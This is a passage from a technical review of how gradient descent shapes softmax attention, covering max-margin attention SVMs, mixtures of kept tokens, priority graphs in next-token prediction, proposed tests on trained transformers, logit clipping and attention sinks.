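where g is the size of the loss's slope. Entries with above-average projections gain weight, and their projections then grow faster. The paper compares this to replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which strategies with above-average fitness spread.

If the logits start out equal, the projections never change order and the gaps between them always grow. The entry with the largest initial projection eventually gets all the weight, even though the layer could reach the same output with many mixtures of values.

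Convergence is slow because the growing values drive the loss toward zero, leaving little gradient for the logits. The paper proves only that the other weights shrink at least as fast as 1/log t. For two entries, we can work out the rate. If Δ is the gap between the projections and h the gap between the logits, then Δ² − 2cosh h stays constant, so the losing entry's weight shrinks like 1/Δ², or about 1/(log t)². If the projections start at 1 and 0, the losing entry still has about 0.6% of the weight at time 1,000,000, compared with about one in a million for the worse token in the earlier two-token example with a fixed head.

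Under squared loss, the error vanishes so quickly that the logits stop moving before the softmax becomes one-hot. Gonon and colleagues saw the weights diverge under squared loss, but they kept the values fixed and chose data on which no blend of tokens could fit the target. When the values are trained too, a blend can fit the target. Slower convergence makes attention sharper, as the paper confirms on regression problems that are harder to optimize. Replacing the softmax with separate sigmoids removes the effect.

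Pretrained language models fit this picture in one respect. The paper compares two 7-billion-parameter models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, and finds that the softmax model puts a much larger share of its attention on the top token. This concentration can make a model fragile. In a toy task where every token reveals the label, changing one token often flipped the answer of a one-layer, one-head softmax model, though the effect faded with more heads and layers.

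The theorem predicts which entry wins but gives no max-margin direction. An attention SVM needs keys and queries, and this model has neither.

### Faster query-key learning

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, vary the ratio ρ between the learning rate of the query-key weights and that of the output-value weights. This ρ is unrelated to token lengths. Their theory covers next-token prediction with a one-layer model. Each sequence contains class tokens, which identify its class, and background tokens, which carry no information about the class. The class tokens are orthogonal to each other and to the background tokens, and all weights start at zero.

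Under these conditions, each weight matrix keeps a fixed direction and only its scale changes. Before attention saturates, the scale of the output-value weights grows like log t and that of the query-key weights grows like ρ(log t)². The square arises because the query-key gradient is proportional to the prediction error times the output-value scale. The error shrinks roughly like 1/t and the scale grows like log t, so their product behaves roughly like (log t)/t, which integrates over time to (log t)²/2.

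In the earlier two-entry model, if the logits learn ρ times as fast as the values, the conserved quantity becomes ρΔ² − 2cosh h. The table shows how much ρ can affect the weights at time 1,000,000, again with initial projections of 1 and 0.

| ρ | Weight on the losing entry | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.6% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 0.005% | 10⁻⁶ |

The loss can therefore be tiny while attention is still almost uniform. Vashisht and Ramaswamy find the same pattern in simulations of their own equations. With ρ = 100, nearly all attention goes to the class tokens, while with ρ = 0.01 it stays close to uniform as the loss approaches zero.

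They then trained transformers with AdamW, a version of Adam, on three datasets in which annotators had marked the relevant words. SQuAD is a question-answering dataset, HateXplain contains hate speech, and the third tests whether a model can match verbs to their subjects. The third column of the table gives test performance, and the last gives the percentage of examples in which relevant words received a large share of the attention.

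| Dataset | Query-key speedup | Test performance, before → after | Examples with focused attention, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20× | 56.1 → 56.9 | 12.7% → 43.0% |
| HateXplain | 30× | 55.7 → 56.9 | 0% → 43.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 100× | 92.4 → 93.4 | 41.7% → 76.9% |

Attention changed far more than performance. Agarwal and colleagues report what looks like the opposite effect on a synthetic Markov-chain task, where a schedule with faster value updates reached focused attention sooner than standard training. The two findings may be compatible, since Vashisht and Ramaswamy compare attention at similar loss, while Agarwal and colleagues measure how quickly training reaches focused attention. Neither group tested the other's task.

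Vashisht and Ramaswamy identify a direction for the query-key matrix, but it follows from the symmetry of their data and doesn't change during training. They don't relate it to a max-margin problem. In their model, attention spreads equally over all the class tokens in a sequence, so it doesn't select a single token even when it is perfectly sharp.

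## When attention keeps several tokens

With a linear head, no mixture of tokens can beat the best single token. But in a full transformer, a small neural network usually processes the attention output, so the head h is nonlinear and a mixture can do better.

Whether a mixture of tokens can be better than every single token depends on the curvature of Y·h. If Y·h is convex, its value at a weighted average of tokens is at most the same weighted average of its values at the tokens, so some single token is at least as good as any mixture. If Y·h is concave, the inequality is reversed and a mixture can be better than every single token.

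### A head that rewards mixing

Tarzanagh and colleagues build a concave example by subtracting a penalty on the length of the output:

h(x) = vᵀx − λ‖x‖².

Suppose the label is +1, the loss is ℓ(u) = −u, and the tokens are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. A mixture with weights sₜ then has squared length Σ sₜ². This is 1 for a single token but only 1/k for an even mixture of k tokens. The best attention weights maximize

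Σₜ sₜγₜ − λ Σₜ sₜ², where γₜ = vᵀxₜ.

Sort the tokens from the highest γ to the lowest, and let gₜ be the gap between γₜ and γₜ₊₁. The paper's lemma states that if some τ ≥ 2 satisfies

g₁ < λ < τ·g_τ/2,

then the best weights keep at least two and at most τ tokens.

This problem also has an exact solution, sₜ = max(0, (γₜ − θ)/(2λ)), where θ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. For three tokens with γ equal to 1, 0.9 and 0.2, it gives these weights:

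| λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

With τ = 2, the lemma covers λ between 0.1 and 0.7. The exact solution keeps two tokens over a wider range, from 0.05 to 0.75. At λ = 0.25, the mixture gives h = 0.83, compared with 0.75 for token 1 alone.

The lemma treats the softmax weights as free variables, so it doesn't show that gradient descent on W finds them. In experiments with one input of ten orthonormal tokens, gradient descent did keep more tokens as λ increased, from one at λ = 0 to all ten once λ was above about 2.

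### A finite part and a growing part

To give token 3 a weight of exactly zero, the norm of W has to go to infinity. But to hold tokens 1 and 2 at 60% and 40%, their logits must differ by ln 1.5, which is finite. Tarzanagh and colleagues therefore propose that W has two parts:

W ≈ W_fin + ‖W‖ · W̄,

where W̄ is a fixed direction of norm 1. The finite part W_fin sets the proportions among the kept tokens. If sₜ* are the final softmax weights, it satisfies

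(xₜ − x_τ)ᵀW_fin z = ln(sₜ*/s_τ*) for any two kept tokens t and τ of the same input.

The direction W̄ comes from a generalized attention SVM, which minimizes ‖W‖_F subject to two kinds of constraints in every input:

- (xₜ − x_τ)ᵀWz = 0 if attention keeps both t and τ,
- (xₜ − x_τ)ᵀWz ≥ 1 if attention keeps t but not τ.

The equalities are necessary because the growing norm multiplies any difference between the kept tokens' scores under W̄, so even a tiny difference would eventually give the higher-scoring token all the weight. When attention keeps one token per input, there are no equalities and the problem reduces to the ordinary attention SVM. When it keeps every token, the solution is zero and nothing forces the weights to diverge.

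For the mixture at λ = 0.25, let the three tokens be the coordinate vectors and write p = Wz. The smallest finite part is about (0.2, −0.2, 0), and the SVM solution is (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), so

p ≈ (0.2, −0.2, 0) + R · (1/3, 1/3, −2/3).

At R = 10, token 3 has about 0.002% of the weight, and the other two still split the rest 60 to 40. The single-token SVM for token 1 would predict the direction (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is 60 degrees away.

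For general heads, this is a proposal that Tarzanagh and colleagues tested. They assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss with a mixture that leaves out some tokens, then work out what W should look like. They don't prove that gradient descent reaches such a mixture or that its direction maximizes the margin.

### The test with a ReLU head

The main test uses the head h(x) = Σⱼ max(0, xⱼ), which applies a ReLU to each coordinate of the attention output and sums the results. This function is convex, so inputs with label +1 favor single tokens. With label −1, Y·h is concave, and mixing tokens helps because positive and negative coordinates cancel. For example, the tokens (1, −1) and (−1, 1) each give h = 1, but an even mixture of them gives 0.

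Tarzanagh and colleagues ran 500 random trials in each of 4, 6, 8 and 10 dimensions. Each problem had three inputs of four tokens, with at least one label of −1. They ran normalized gradient descent for 2,000 steps of length 0.1. They counted a token as kept if its final softmax weight was above 10⁻³ and as suppressed if it was below 10⁻⁶, and they excluded problems with any weight in between.

They then compared the trained W with three predictions. The single-token SVM, applied to the token with the highest weight in each input, fitted poorly. The generalized SVM direction fitted much better, and adding the finite part improved the fit further. In the larger dimensions, the average correlation between this last prediction and W was above 0.99.

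That average describes only runs that separated the kept tokens cleanly from the rest. Among the problems that remained, the fit got worse as the largest weight on a suppressed token rose, so the excluded problems would probably have lowered the average. Some of them may have needed more steps. Others may have had a kept token with a true final weight of, say, 0.0005, and the thresholds don't distinguish these cases.

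As in the group's experiments with separate keys and queries, the prediction uses the tokens that the trained model keeps. Here it also uses their proportions, so it tests only the direction of W.

In the three-token example, the kept tokens are enough to determine the direction of p. The entries of the gradient for p always sum to zero, so a run that starts at the origin, keeps tokens 1 and 2 in a fixed ratio and diverges must end up pointing along (1, 1, −2), whether or not training maximizes a margin. With three inputs of four tokens, the kept tokens usually don't determine how the logit gaps to the suppressed tokens compare with each other. The single-token SVM also used the trained model's choices and fit poorly, so using those choices doesn't guarantee a good fit.

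Tarzanagh and colleagues chose the size of the growing part to maximize the correlation with W, which gives the full prediction another advantage. They call this work an initial approach and say that the filtering and the imperfect correlations, among other points, need further study. In the experiments with the penalty λ‖x‖², the correlation stayed above 0.95 but fell as attention kept more tokens.

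### Mixtures under a linear value map

A mixture can also be best when nothing nonlinear follows the attention layer, if the target is a mixture. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies a task where the query names q of the T positions and the model must output the average of the tokens there. The tokens are independent Gaussian vectors, so no single token can substitute for the average. The value map is linear and the loss is the squared error.

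They train W and the value matrix together from zero on the expected loss. When each position has its own one-hot code, the part of W that acts on these codes always has the form

W(t) = C(t) · (I − J/T),

where J is the matrix of ones. C(t) grows with training, and each requested position gets the softmax weight

1 / (q + (T − q)e^(−C)),

which tends to 1/q. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss goes to zero, at a rate of about 1/t.

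This result agrees exactly with the generalized SVM. The matrix I − J/T gives all requested positions the same logit, 1 above the others. The constraints treat all positions alike and the SVM solution is unique, so the solution must have the form aI + bJ. The smallest such matrix that meets the constraints is I − J/T. The finite part is zero because the proportions are equal. Here the task determines the kept tokens before training, so we don't have to infer them from the trained model.

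*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* extends this kind of result to targets that average K fixed positions and then apply a linear map, optionally followed by a ReLU or leaky ReLU. Examples include a convolution layer with average pooling and a graph convolution in which every node has the same number of neighbors. The student's attention depends only on position, and its excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, with matching upper and lower bounds.

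In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, attention settles on a single entry because each entry has its own trainable value vector, so training can make one entry supply the whole output. The averaging tasks produce mixtures instead because all tokens share one value matrix and one random token contains no information about the others.

### Priority graphs in next-token prediction

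Another reason to keep several tokens is that the same context in a text can have different continuations. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, show how to work out which tokens attention keeps, using only the training data. Their one-layer model uses the last token of a sequence as the query, and only W is trained.

Each last token k has its own priority graph, because the right ranking can depend on the query. For every training sequence that ends in k, the graph has an arrow from the correct next token to every other token in the sequence. An arrow from i to j means that i should get more attention than j when k is the query.

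The arrows may contradict each other. Two tokens belong to the same strongly connected component if each can reach the other by following arrows. Tokens in the same component have equal priority, and the SVM minimizes ‖W‖_F subject to

- (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀWe_k = 0 if i and j are in the same component of graph k,
- (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀWe_k ≥ 1 if there is an arrow from i to j but no path back,

where eᵢ is the embedding of token i. These are the constraints of the generalized SVM, but now the graph determines which tokens must tie.

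Given a new sequence, the trained layer first suppresses every token that ranks below another token in the sequence, a step Li and colleagues call hard retrieval. It then divides its attention among the remaining equal-priority tokens, a step they call soft composition.

### A three-token graph

Let the vocabulary be *a*, *b* and *c*, with orthonormal embeddings. The training set has five sequences, each containing every token once and ending in *c*. The next token is *a* in three of them and *b* in the other two.

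The first three sequences give the arrows a → b and a → c, and the other two give b → a and b → c. So a and b form one component, and c ranks below both. The SVM requires Wc to give a and b equal logits, at least 1 above the logit of c. Its solution is Wc = (1/3, 1/3, −2/3).

The finite part comes from the loss. Li and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the softmax weight on the correct next token, so the average loss is

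−0.6 ln s_a − 0.4 ln s_b.

Its lowest value is at s_a = 0.6, s_b = 0.4 and s_c = 0. The concave head produced the same mixture, with the same W, at λ = 0.25. Here the mixture comes from disagreement between training sequences, not from the head. The ordinary attention SVM has no solution here, because it would have to rank a above b and b above a for the same query.

A single sequence can keep the weights from diverging. Suppose the training set has a million such sequences in the same proportions, plus one in which the next token is c. The arrows from c to a and b put all three tokens into one component, so the SVM solution becomes zero and the weights stay finite. Token c keeps about a millionth of the attention, and a's logit settles about 13 above c's. For much of training, this run would be hard to tell from one that diverges.

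Contradictions can also arise when each sequence has only one correct next token. Suppose every sequence ends in the same token q, and the next token is a after (a, b, q), b after (b, c, q) and c after (c, a, q). No weights can rank a above b, b above c and c above a. The trained layer gives a, b and c equal logits and splits its attention evenly between the two candidates in each sequence.

### When convergence is global

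Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a constant step size reaches this solution from any starting point. Within the subspace that sets proportions inside components, W converges to a unique finite part. If the SVM solution isn't zero, the norm of W goes to infinity and its direction converges to that solution. The theorem needs the logarithmic loss and two conditions:

- The head reads exactly 1 from the embedding of the correct next token and 0 from every other embedding.
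- The correct next token appears somewhere in the input.

These conditions make the loss convex. If the correct token y appears m times and the tokens have logits aₜ, the loss is

ln Σₜ exp(aₜ) − a_y − ln m.

The first term is a convex function of the logits, the second is linear, and the logits are linear in W. The loss is therefore convex in W, so gradient descent can't converge to a suboptimal local direction.

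This result requires a fairly special model. The first condition requires linearly independent embeddings, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens needs at least 50,000 dimensions. The second condition limits the layer to copying tokens from its input. If the correct token is missing from the input, every attention pattern gives the same output for that token, so the sequence has no effect on training.

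Li and colleagues tested the theorem on 100 random datasets with a vocabulary of six tokens. After 4,000 steps of normalized gradient descent, the average correlation between W and the SVM solution was about 0.987, and the finite part was within 0.01 of its predicted value. On datasets whose graphs had no cycles, the correlation was above 0.99. This test is stronger than the one with the ReLU head because the graphs come from the data, not from the trained weights.

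They also prove convergence of the regularization path for other decreasing losses with bounded slope, provided the best finite parts form a bounded set. With ℓ(u) = −u, however, the average loss in the three-token example would be −0.6s_a − 0.4s_b, which is lowest when token a gets all the attention. No finite part achieves that, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the layer would keep only the more frequent continuation.

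With squared loss or a more general head, gradient descent sometimes reached a local solution. To describe these runs, Li and colleagues built new graphs from the tokens the trained model had selected, so the kept tokens were again identified only after training. The runs matched the SVMs built from these graphs better than they matched the global SVM. In the experiments with squared loss, attention selected one token per sequence. With cross-entropy loss it could keep several, but the finite part didn't fully match the prediction.

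Li and colleagues present their theorem as a formal version of the split that Tarzanagh's group proposed, and relate it to logistic regression on data that no classifier can separate completely. But the proposal was about attention followed by a nonlinear network, and it remains unproved for that case. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) studies contexts with several possible next tokens, in a model without trained attention.

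### Later extensions

Requiring the next token to appear in the input is severely restrictive for language. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2024) relaxes this requirement by also training the layer after attention. Each token has a fixed successor, which this layer learns first. Attention then has to select the token whose successor comes next. In the paper's example, the vocabulary is subject, verb, object and punctuation mark. After "subject, verb", attention selects the verb, and the layer after attention maps it to its successor, the object.

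In return, Huang and colleagues restrict the ranking. For a given query, no token may rank above one token and below another, which rules out cycles and even chains such as a over b over c. This restriction helps them derive the finite-time rates mentioned earlier. Tokens that were never compared with others in training rank between the preferred and the suppressed ones. If a new sentence contains no preferred token, attention therefore goes to an uncompared token before a suppressed one.

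Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, define a topic as a set of priority graphs and study a model trained on two topics at once. Combining the datasets only adds arrows to the graphs, so a strict ranking from one topic can become a tie but can't reverse. They also prove that the model can leave the topic of its input only if some lower-priority token appears more often than every higher-priority one.

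That second result depends on evaluating W at norm 1, where softmax still spreads attention across tokens. At that norm, a's logit in the three-token example is about 1.2 above c's, so four copies of c together get more attention than one a. At norm 10 it would take about 200,000 copies, and in the limit of infinite norm no number of copies is enough.

In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) derive which tokens attention keeps in binary classification from token frequencies. They take one large gradient step on the token embeddings, then freeze them and train the vector p by gradient flow. The first step moves each embedding along the value head v, in proportion to how much more often the token appears with one label than with the other. They assume that each input contains exactly one token that appears with only one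 label, and that its other tokens are equally common with both.

Under these conditions the norm of p diverges. If the direction of p converges, the limit selects every informative token and has the largest margin for the tokens it selects. Ties are possible, so the limit might also select some uninformative tokens, though never all. It selects only the informative tokens if that selection has a clearly larger margin than any other and the dimension is high enough.

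The theorem requires more than 10⁸⁹ dimensions for ten inputs of ten tokens. Even so, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on movie and business reviews after training all the embeddings to convergence in models with one and two attention layers. Words that predicted the label more strongly tended to have higher logits.

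## Testing the prediction on a trained model

A trained attention head has converged to max-margin selection if it selects locally optimal tokens, its weights keep growing, and their direction approaches the attention SVM solution for those tokens. The test has to measure the direction, because sharp attention and growing weights occur along any direction that gives one token in each input the highest logit.

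One version of the test uses the head's weights from the end of the original training run. Another freezes the rest of the network, saves the head's inputs and values for a fixed set of examples, and continues training only the head's query and key weights by gradient descent without weight decay. The frozen version is much closer to the setting of the theorems, so it makes sense to run it first. If it succeeds, the prediction holds for realistic inputs, but the original training run may still have ended far from the SVM direction.

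### Scores from the loss

The saved tokens should be the vectors that enter the query and key matrices, after any layer normalization. A full transformer has no fixed vector v that maps the head's output to an answer, so we have to compute the token scores from the loss. To score a token, we force all of the head's attention onto it, leave the rest of the network unchanged and record the loss. The lower the loss, the higher the score. In the basic model, this gives the same ranking as Y·vᵀx because the loss function is decreasing.

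This method takes one forward pass per token. A faster estimate is the dot product of the token's value vector with the negative gradient of the loss at the head's output, which scores every token after a single backward pass. The estimate is accurate only if the later layers respond almost linearly to the head, so it is worth comparing the two methods on a few inputs.

We also need the loss under the head's actual attention. If this is lower than the loss with all attention on any single token, a mixture works better, and the generalized SVM for several tokens applies instead. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a transformer trained on transitive inference (deducing A > C from A > B and B > C) ended up with almost uniform attention. The paper conjectures that the task treats all positions and symbols alike, so concentrating attention on one of them would only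 shrink the classifier's margin.

If single tokens suffice, we treat the token with the highest logit in each input as selected, solve the attention SVM for this choice and find the neighbor tokens. Every selected token should outscore its neighbors. Shuffling the scores within each input shows how often this happens by chance. If the scores had nothing to do with attention, a selected token with one neighbor would outscore it half the time, and 20 such inputs would all pass in about one in a million shuffles. An input without neighbors always passes, so it provides no evidence.

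### The cosine and its controls

The next step is to compute the cosine between the trained weights and W_mm, the SVM solution for the norm that fits the parameterization and the optimizer. With gradient descent, this is the Frobenius norm if W is trained directly and the nuclear norm if K and Q are trained separately.

A positive cosine is not evidence of convergence, because we read the selected tokens off W itself. With the Frobenius norm, W_mm is a sum of token differences with weights λᵢₜ. The inner product of W and W_mm is therefore the sum of W's logit gaps with the same weights, which add up to ‖W_mm‖². It follows that

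cosine ≥ (margin of W) / (largest possible margin).

Any W that selects these tokens has a positive margin, and so a positive cosine with their SVM direction. In the running example, every direction within a range of 138 degrees selects C. Directions drawn at random from this range have an average cosine of 0.72 with C's SVM direction.

The cosine with the SVM direction can be very high from the start of training. In the running example, it is already 0.95 for the first step from the origin. After half a million steps of size 0.002, p is about 10 degrees from the SVM direction but only 8 degrees from the direction of the first step. With a single input, orthonormal tokens and equal non-optimal scores, the first step points exactly along the SVM direction, so the cosine is 1 from the beginning and doesn't help test whether long training increases the margin.

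The SVM solution therefore has to fit better than several alternatives:

| Alternative | What an equally good fit would mean |
|---|---|
| Direction of the first gradient step | The alignment may come from early training |
| Random weights that select the same tokens | The selection alone explains the cosine |
| SVM solution for another choice of tokens | The chosen tokens don't determine the direction |
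| SVM solution for another norm | These data can't show which norm training minimizes |

Tarzanagh and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in their test with a ReLU head, where the single-token SVM served as the alternative.

Anyone who tests many heads and reports the best one also has to correct for the search. A vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads, of which about seven would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) makes this correction when testing whether attention heads align with directions that represent concepts. It compares each head with 5,000 random directions that have the same covariance structure as the model's representations, and repeats the whole search over heads for each random draw. The best result from the real search is then compared with the best results from the random searches. The same method would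 work here with random weights that select the same tokens.

### A result that would refute the claim

A cosine of 0.9 could mean slow convergence or convergence to a different direction. To tell these apart, we can split W into a part along W_mm and a part orthogonal to it. If W converges to the SVM direction, the orthogonal part must grow more slowly than the norm of W, as it does in the running example.

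Suppose the cosine is 0.9 and training continues until the norm has doubled. The cosine will rise to about 0.98 if the sideways part stays the same size, but will remain at 0.9 if the sideways part doubles too. A cosine that stays flat while the norm doubles several times would refute the claim. This test could help explain the runs by Gonon and colleagues in which the cosine reached only 0.8 to 0.95.

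Short steps of constant length double the norm much sooner than ordinary gradient steps do. To check the growth law, one can plot the norm against log t in a separate run with ordinary steps. The curve should approach a straight line with slope ‖W_mm‖. If it levels off instead, and neither weight decay nor numerical precision explains this, the head has not converged in the sense of the theorems.

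The token scores can also refute the claim. If W keeps growing in a fixed direction even though a neighbor scores higher than the selected token in some input, the head has converged to a selection that is not locally optimal.

### The vision-transformer experiment

In 2023, Tarzanagh and colleagues looked for signs of max-margin selection in a full model. They trained ViT-base, a standard vision transformer, from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs at a fixed learning rate of 0.003. They split each image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and examined how strongly the [CLS] token attended to each one.

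They averaged the attention map over the model's 12 heads and measured its sparsity as 1/Σ sₜ², where sₜ is the average weight on patch t. This number is 1 if all the attention goes to one patch and 256 if it is uniform. They also tracked the Frobenius norm of the last layer's key-query matrix. During training, attention moved from a dense, random pattern to a few salient patches while the norm grew. They conclude that the results agree with the theory and say the highlighted patches conceptually correspond to its optimal tokens.

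The results are consistent with the theory, but also with convergence to many other directions. Tarzanagh and colleagues did not compute token scores, solve an attention SVM or measure a cosine for this model. Averaging over heads also makes it impossible to tell whether each head selected one patch. The sparsity measure would be 12 if each of the 12 heads put all its attention on a different patch, but also if every head spread its attention evenly over the same 12 patches.

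Sharpness can also come from training settings that have little to do with the task, such as the higher query-key learning rate that Vashisht and Ramaswamy used.

A direct test on this model looks feasible in the frozen version. It could start by training one head on 64 saved images. ViT-base uses vectors with 768 entries, and each head's K and Q have 64 columns, so with at most 64 images the attention SVM has a solution for almost all data, and the limit on its rank has no effect. The full training set has 50,000 images, which would give one head about 12.8 million constraints.

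### Whether anyone has measured alignment

Vasudeva and colleagues measured alignment only in one-layer models on synthetic data, not in their experiments with BERT and image models.

The later studies come closer to testing the prediction on a full trained transformer, but still don't test it directly. Gonon and colleagues trained Llama- and GPT-2-style transformers with 2 to 32 layers on their matching task. They measured whether heads in these models attended to the correct positions, but made the comparison with the SVM only in their reduced model, which has a single trained matrix. They leave open whether training K and Q separately would lead to the nuclear-norm solution.

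The two-layer model that Wu and colleagues trained on reviews had layer normalization and a skip connection. It fitted the training data far better than their one-layer model, with a loss of about 10⁻⁵ compared with about 10⁻¹. They found higher logits for words that predict the label more strongly, which supports the part of the theory about which words get attention. But many different vectors p could produce the same pattern, and Wu and colleagues did not compare p with the max-margin solution on these data.

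A brief literature search found no study that measured alignment with an attention SVM in a full transformer, though such a study may exist.

### Many heads and changing inputs

If the outputs of all heads were added together before a linear readout, the other heads would change the slope of the loss but not the ranking of the tokens. But the layers after attention are nonlinear, so one head's token scores, and therefore their ranking, can depend on what the other heads attend to.

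Redundant heads make these scores hard to measure. If another head supplies the same information, forcing one head's attention onto a different token may barely change the loss. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) note in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* that many heads learn similar representations in practice. In their theoretical model, the heads are unspecialized at first and then align with different signals one after another. A head that specializes late has had less time to approach its limiting direction, even if the model has trained for a long time.

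Ten aligned heads in one layer are also weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations, because heads can be redundant. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the heads of LLaMA-3.1 8B were almost independent before pretraining, but could largely be predicted from each other with a linear formula afterward. In OLMo-2, another language model, the key projections of heads in the same layer overlapped more and more during training. The query projections did so more slowly, and the value projections changed little.

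The theorems also assume fixed tokens, but in a deep network the tokens that reach a head change as the earlier layers train. W is a sum of past updates, many of them computed from earlier versions of the tokens. If the norm of W grows like log t, it reaches half its final value after √T steps of a T-step run, or a thousand steps in a run of a million. Solving the SVM with the tokens from several checkpoints can show how much this matters. If the solution moves by 20 degrees between checkpoints, the final cosine between W and the solution can't show that W has converged to a fixed direction.

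The size of the attention SVM is another difficulty with language models. Every position in a text acts as a query with its own set of earlier tokens, so one text of 512 tokens gives 130,816 constraints per head. Many language models also use rotary position codes, which rotate keys and queries by angles that depend on their positions. No single matrix W then gives all the logits, so the attention SVM would need a different formulation.

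Most large training runs also stop at a fixed budget, while the loss is still well above its floor, so further training would still change the weights. Continuing to train a single head on frozen inputs shows how that head would develop on those inputs, but not how the full model would have developed, because its other weights would have kept changing too.

### Normalized and clipped logits

Developers of large models often limit attention logits because very large ones can destabilize training. Some of the methods they use prevent the divergence that the theorems describe.

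Query-key normalization rescales every query and key to a fixed length before taking their dot product. Suppose both have 64 entries and length 8, and the layer divides the dot product by 8, as is common. All logits then lie between −8 and 8, however large K and Q become. Attention can still look saturated. If the selected token has a logit of 8 and the other 999 tokens have logits of −8, the selected token gets 99.99% of the weight.

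In such a layer, the weight norm can grow while the softmax weights stay the same. Multiplying Q by a constant has no effect on the logits, so the gradient is perpendicular to Q and every gradient step makes Q longer. Many versions of the method multiply the logits by a trainable factor, whose growth could sharpen attention instead. Training would then probably favor a large gap between normalized logits, but the theorems covered so far don't address this case.

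Soft capping replaces a logit a with c·tanh(a/c), which keeps it between −c and c. This again bounds the gaps between logits, and it changes the constraints because the capped logits are no longer linear in W.

Another kind of clipping shrinks a head's query and key weights whenever its largest logit exceeds a threshold, such as 100. For a single matrix W, this scales W down without changing its direction. If a run keeps hitting the threshold, W can settle only where the negative gradient is parallel to W, which is also the condition for a minimum under weight decay. The finite-norm minimizer is then a better prediction than the SVM direction, although their directions may be close if the threshold allows large gaps between logits.

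A large maximum logit doesn't necessarily mean the margin is large. The growth law for ordinary gradient descent applies to the smallest gap between a selected token and its competitors. In the earlier two-token example, a gap of 100 would take a time of about 10⁴³ to reach. A logit of 100 can appear much sooner if one input is far easier to separate than the others, or if all keys share a component that adds the same amount to every logit. A test of the prediction therefore needs to record the smallest gap as well as the largest logit.

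### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are the most familiar case of strong selection in language models. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a sink as a token that gets disproportionate attention but carries little information. They report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token gets the most attention in 98% of heads. Sinks also form on separator tokens in BERT and on background patches in vision transformers.

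Token scores can account for sinks in principle, because a token can have the highest score in its input without being informative. The softmax weights must add up to one, so a head that has nothing useful to add must still attend to some token. If the values of all ordinary tokens would raise the loss and the first token's value is close to zero, the first token is optimal. Similarly, in the running example with label −1, A is optimal although it contributes nothing to the output.

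Su and colleagues discuss this idea as the no-op theory, along with the theory that the sink supplies a constant bias. We can test between the two by setting the head's output to zero on inputs where it attends to the sink. Under the no-op theory, this should barely change the loss, while forcing attention onto any ordinary token should raise it. Under the bias theory, zeroing the output should raise the loss, and adding back a constant vector should undo most of the increase.

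*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* attributes attention sinks to training, during which a token with an early lead can end up with all the attention. The scores at the end of training can't test this explanation, because training adapts the values to the attention pattern, and the sink token may have the highest score only because it became the sink. A better test would train the model from several starting points and check whether a different token becomes the sink.

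The same paper trained two-layer transformers to complete a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in a sequence of random ones. It counted a head as a sink head if the head put more than 90% of its attention on the first token at the random positions. Attention functions with positive weights that add up to one produced more sink heads than functions without this normalization. This fits the paper's explanation, but it also fits the no-op theory, because without normalization a head can lower all its weights at once.

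*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) cites an earlier result in which adding a gate that can turn down the output of attention cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The no-op theory predicts this drop, because a head that can close its gate no longer needs to attend to a token with a harmless value. But the paper also shows that the gate weakens the gradients that reach the sink's value during training, which could explain the drop instead.

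Some proposed benefits of sinks involve the whole network. For example, *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* lists the explanation that sinks keep the representations of different tokens from collapsing into each other. If this benefit depends on many heads at once, changing one head's attention may not reveal it, and the sink's score for that head could be too low.

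The margin might also help explain which token becomes a sink. Sinks often coincide with massive activations, a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest. Layer normalization removes the extra length, but the token's direction can still differ enough from that of ordinary tokens to make it easy to separate. Since gradient descent can favor a large-margin choice over the optimal tokens, a sink could be an easily separated local choice rather than the one with the lowest loss. One could check this by comparing the sink's score with those of its neighbors and with the highest score in the input.

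### What a confirmed result would tell an interpreter

Suppose a head passes all these tests. An interpreter could then say that, in the inputs tested, the head selects tokens that lower the training loss more than their closest competitors would. The SVM solution would also show which comparisons between tokens determine the head's weights. If gradient descent trained W directly, the logit difference between two tokens x and x′ in a new input with query z is proportional to

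Σ λᵢₜ · (x̂ᵢ − xᵢₜ)ᵀ(x − x′) · zᵢᵀz.

Each term compares the new pair of tokens with a training pair, made up of a selected token and one of its neighbors, and compares the new query with the query from the same training input. The largest terms link the head's choice in the new input to particular training examples. When K and Q train separately, the corresponding sum gives the singular directions of KQᵀ but not the singular values, so the breakdown is less complete.

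Passing these tests wouldn't show that the selected token is meaningful, because an attention sink with a harmless value could pass them too. It also wouldn't show that the model's answer depends on the head. To test that, an interpreter would have to remove the head's output or change its attention, then measure how the answer changes.
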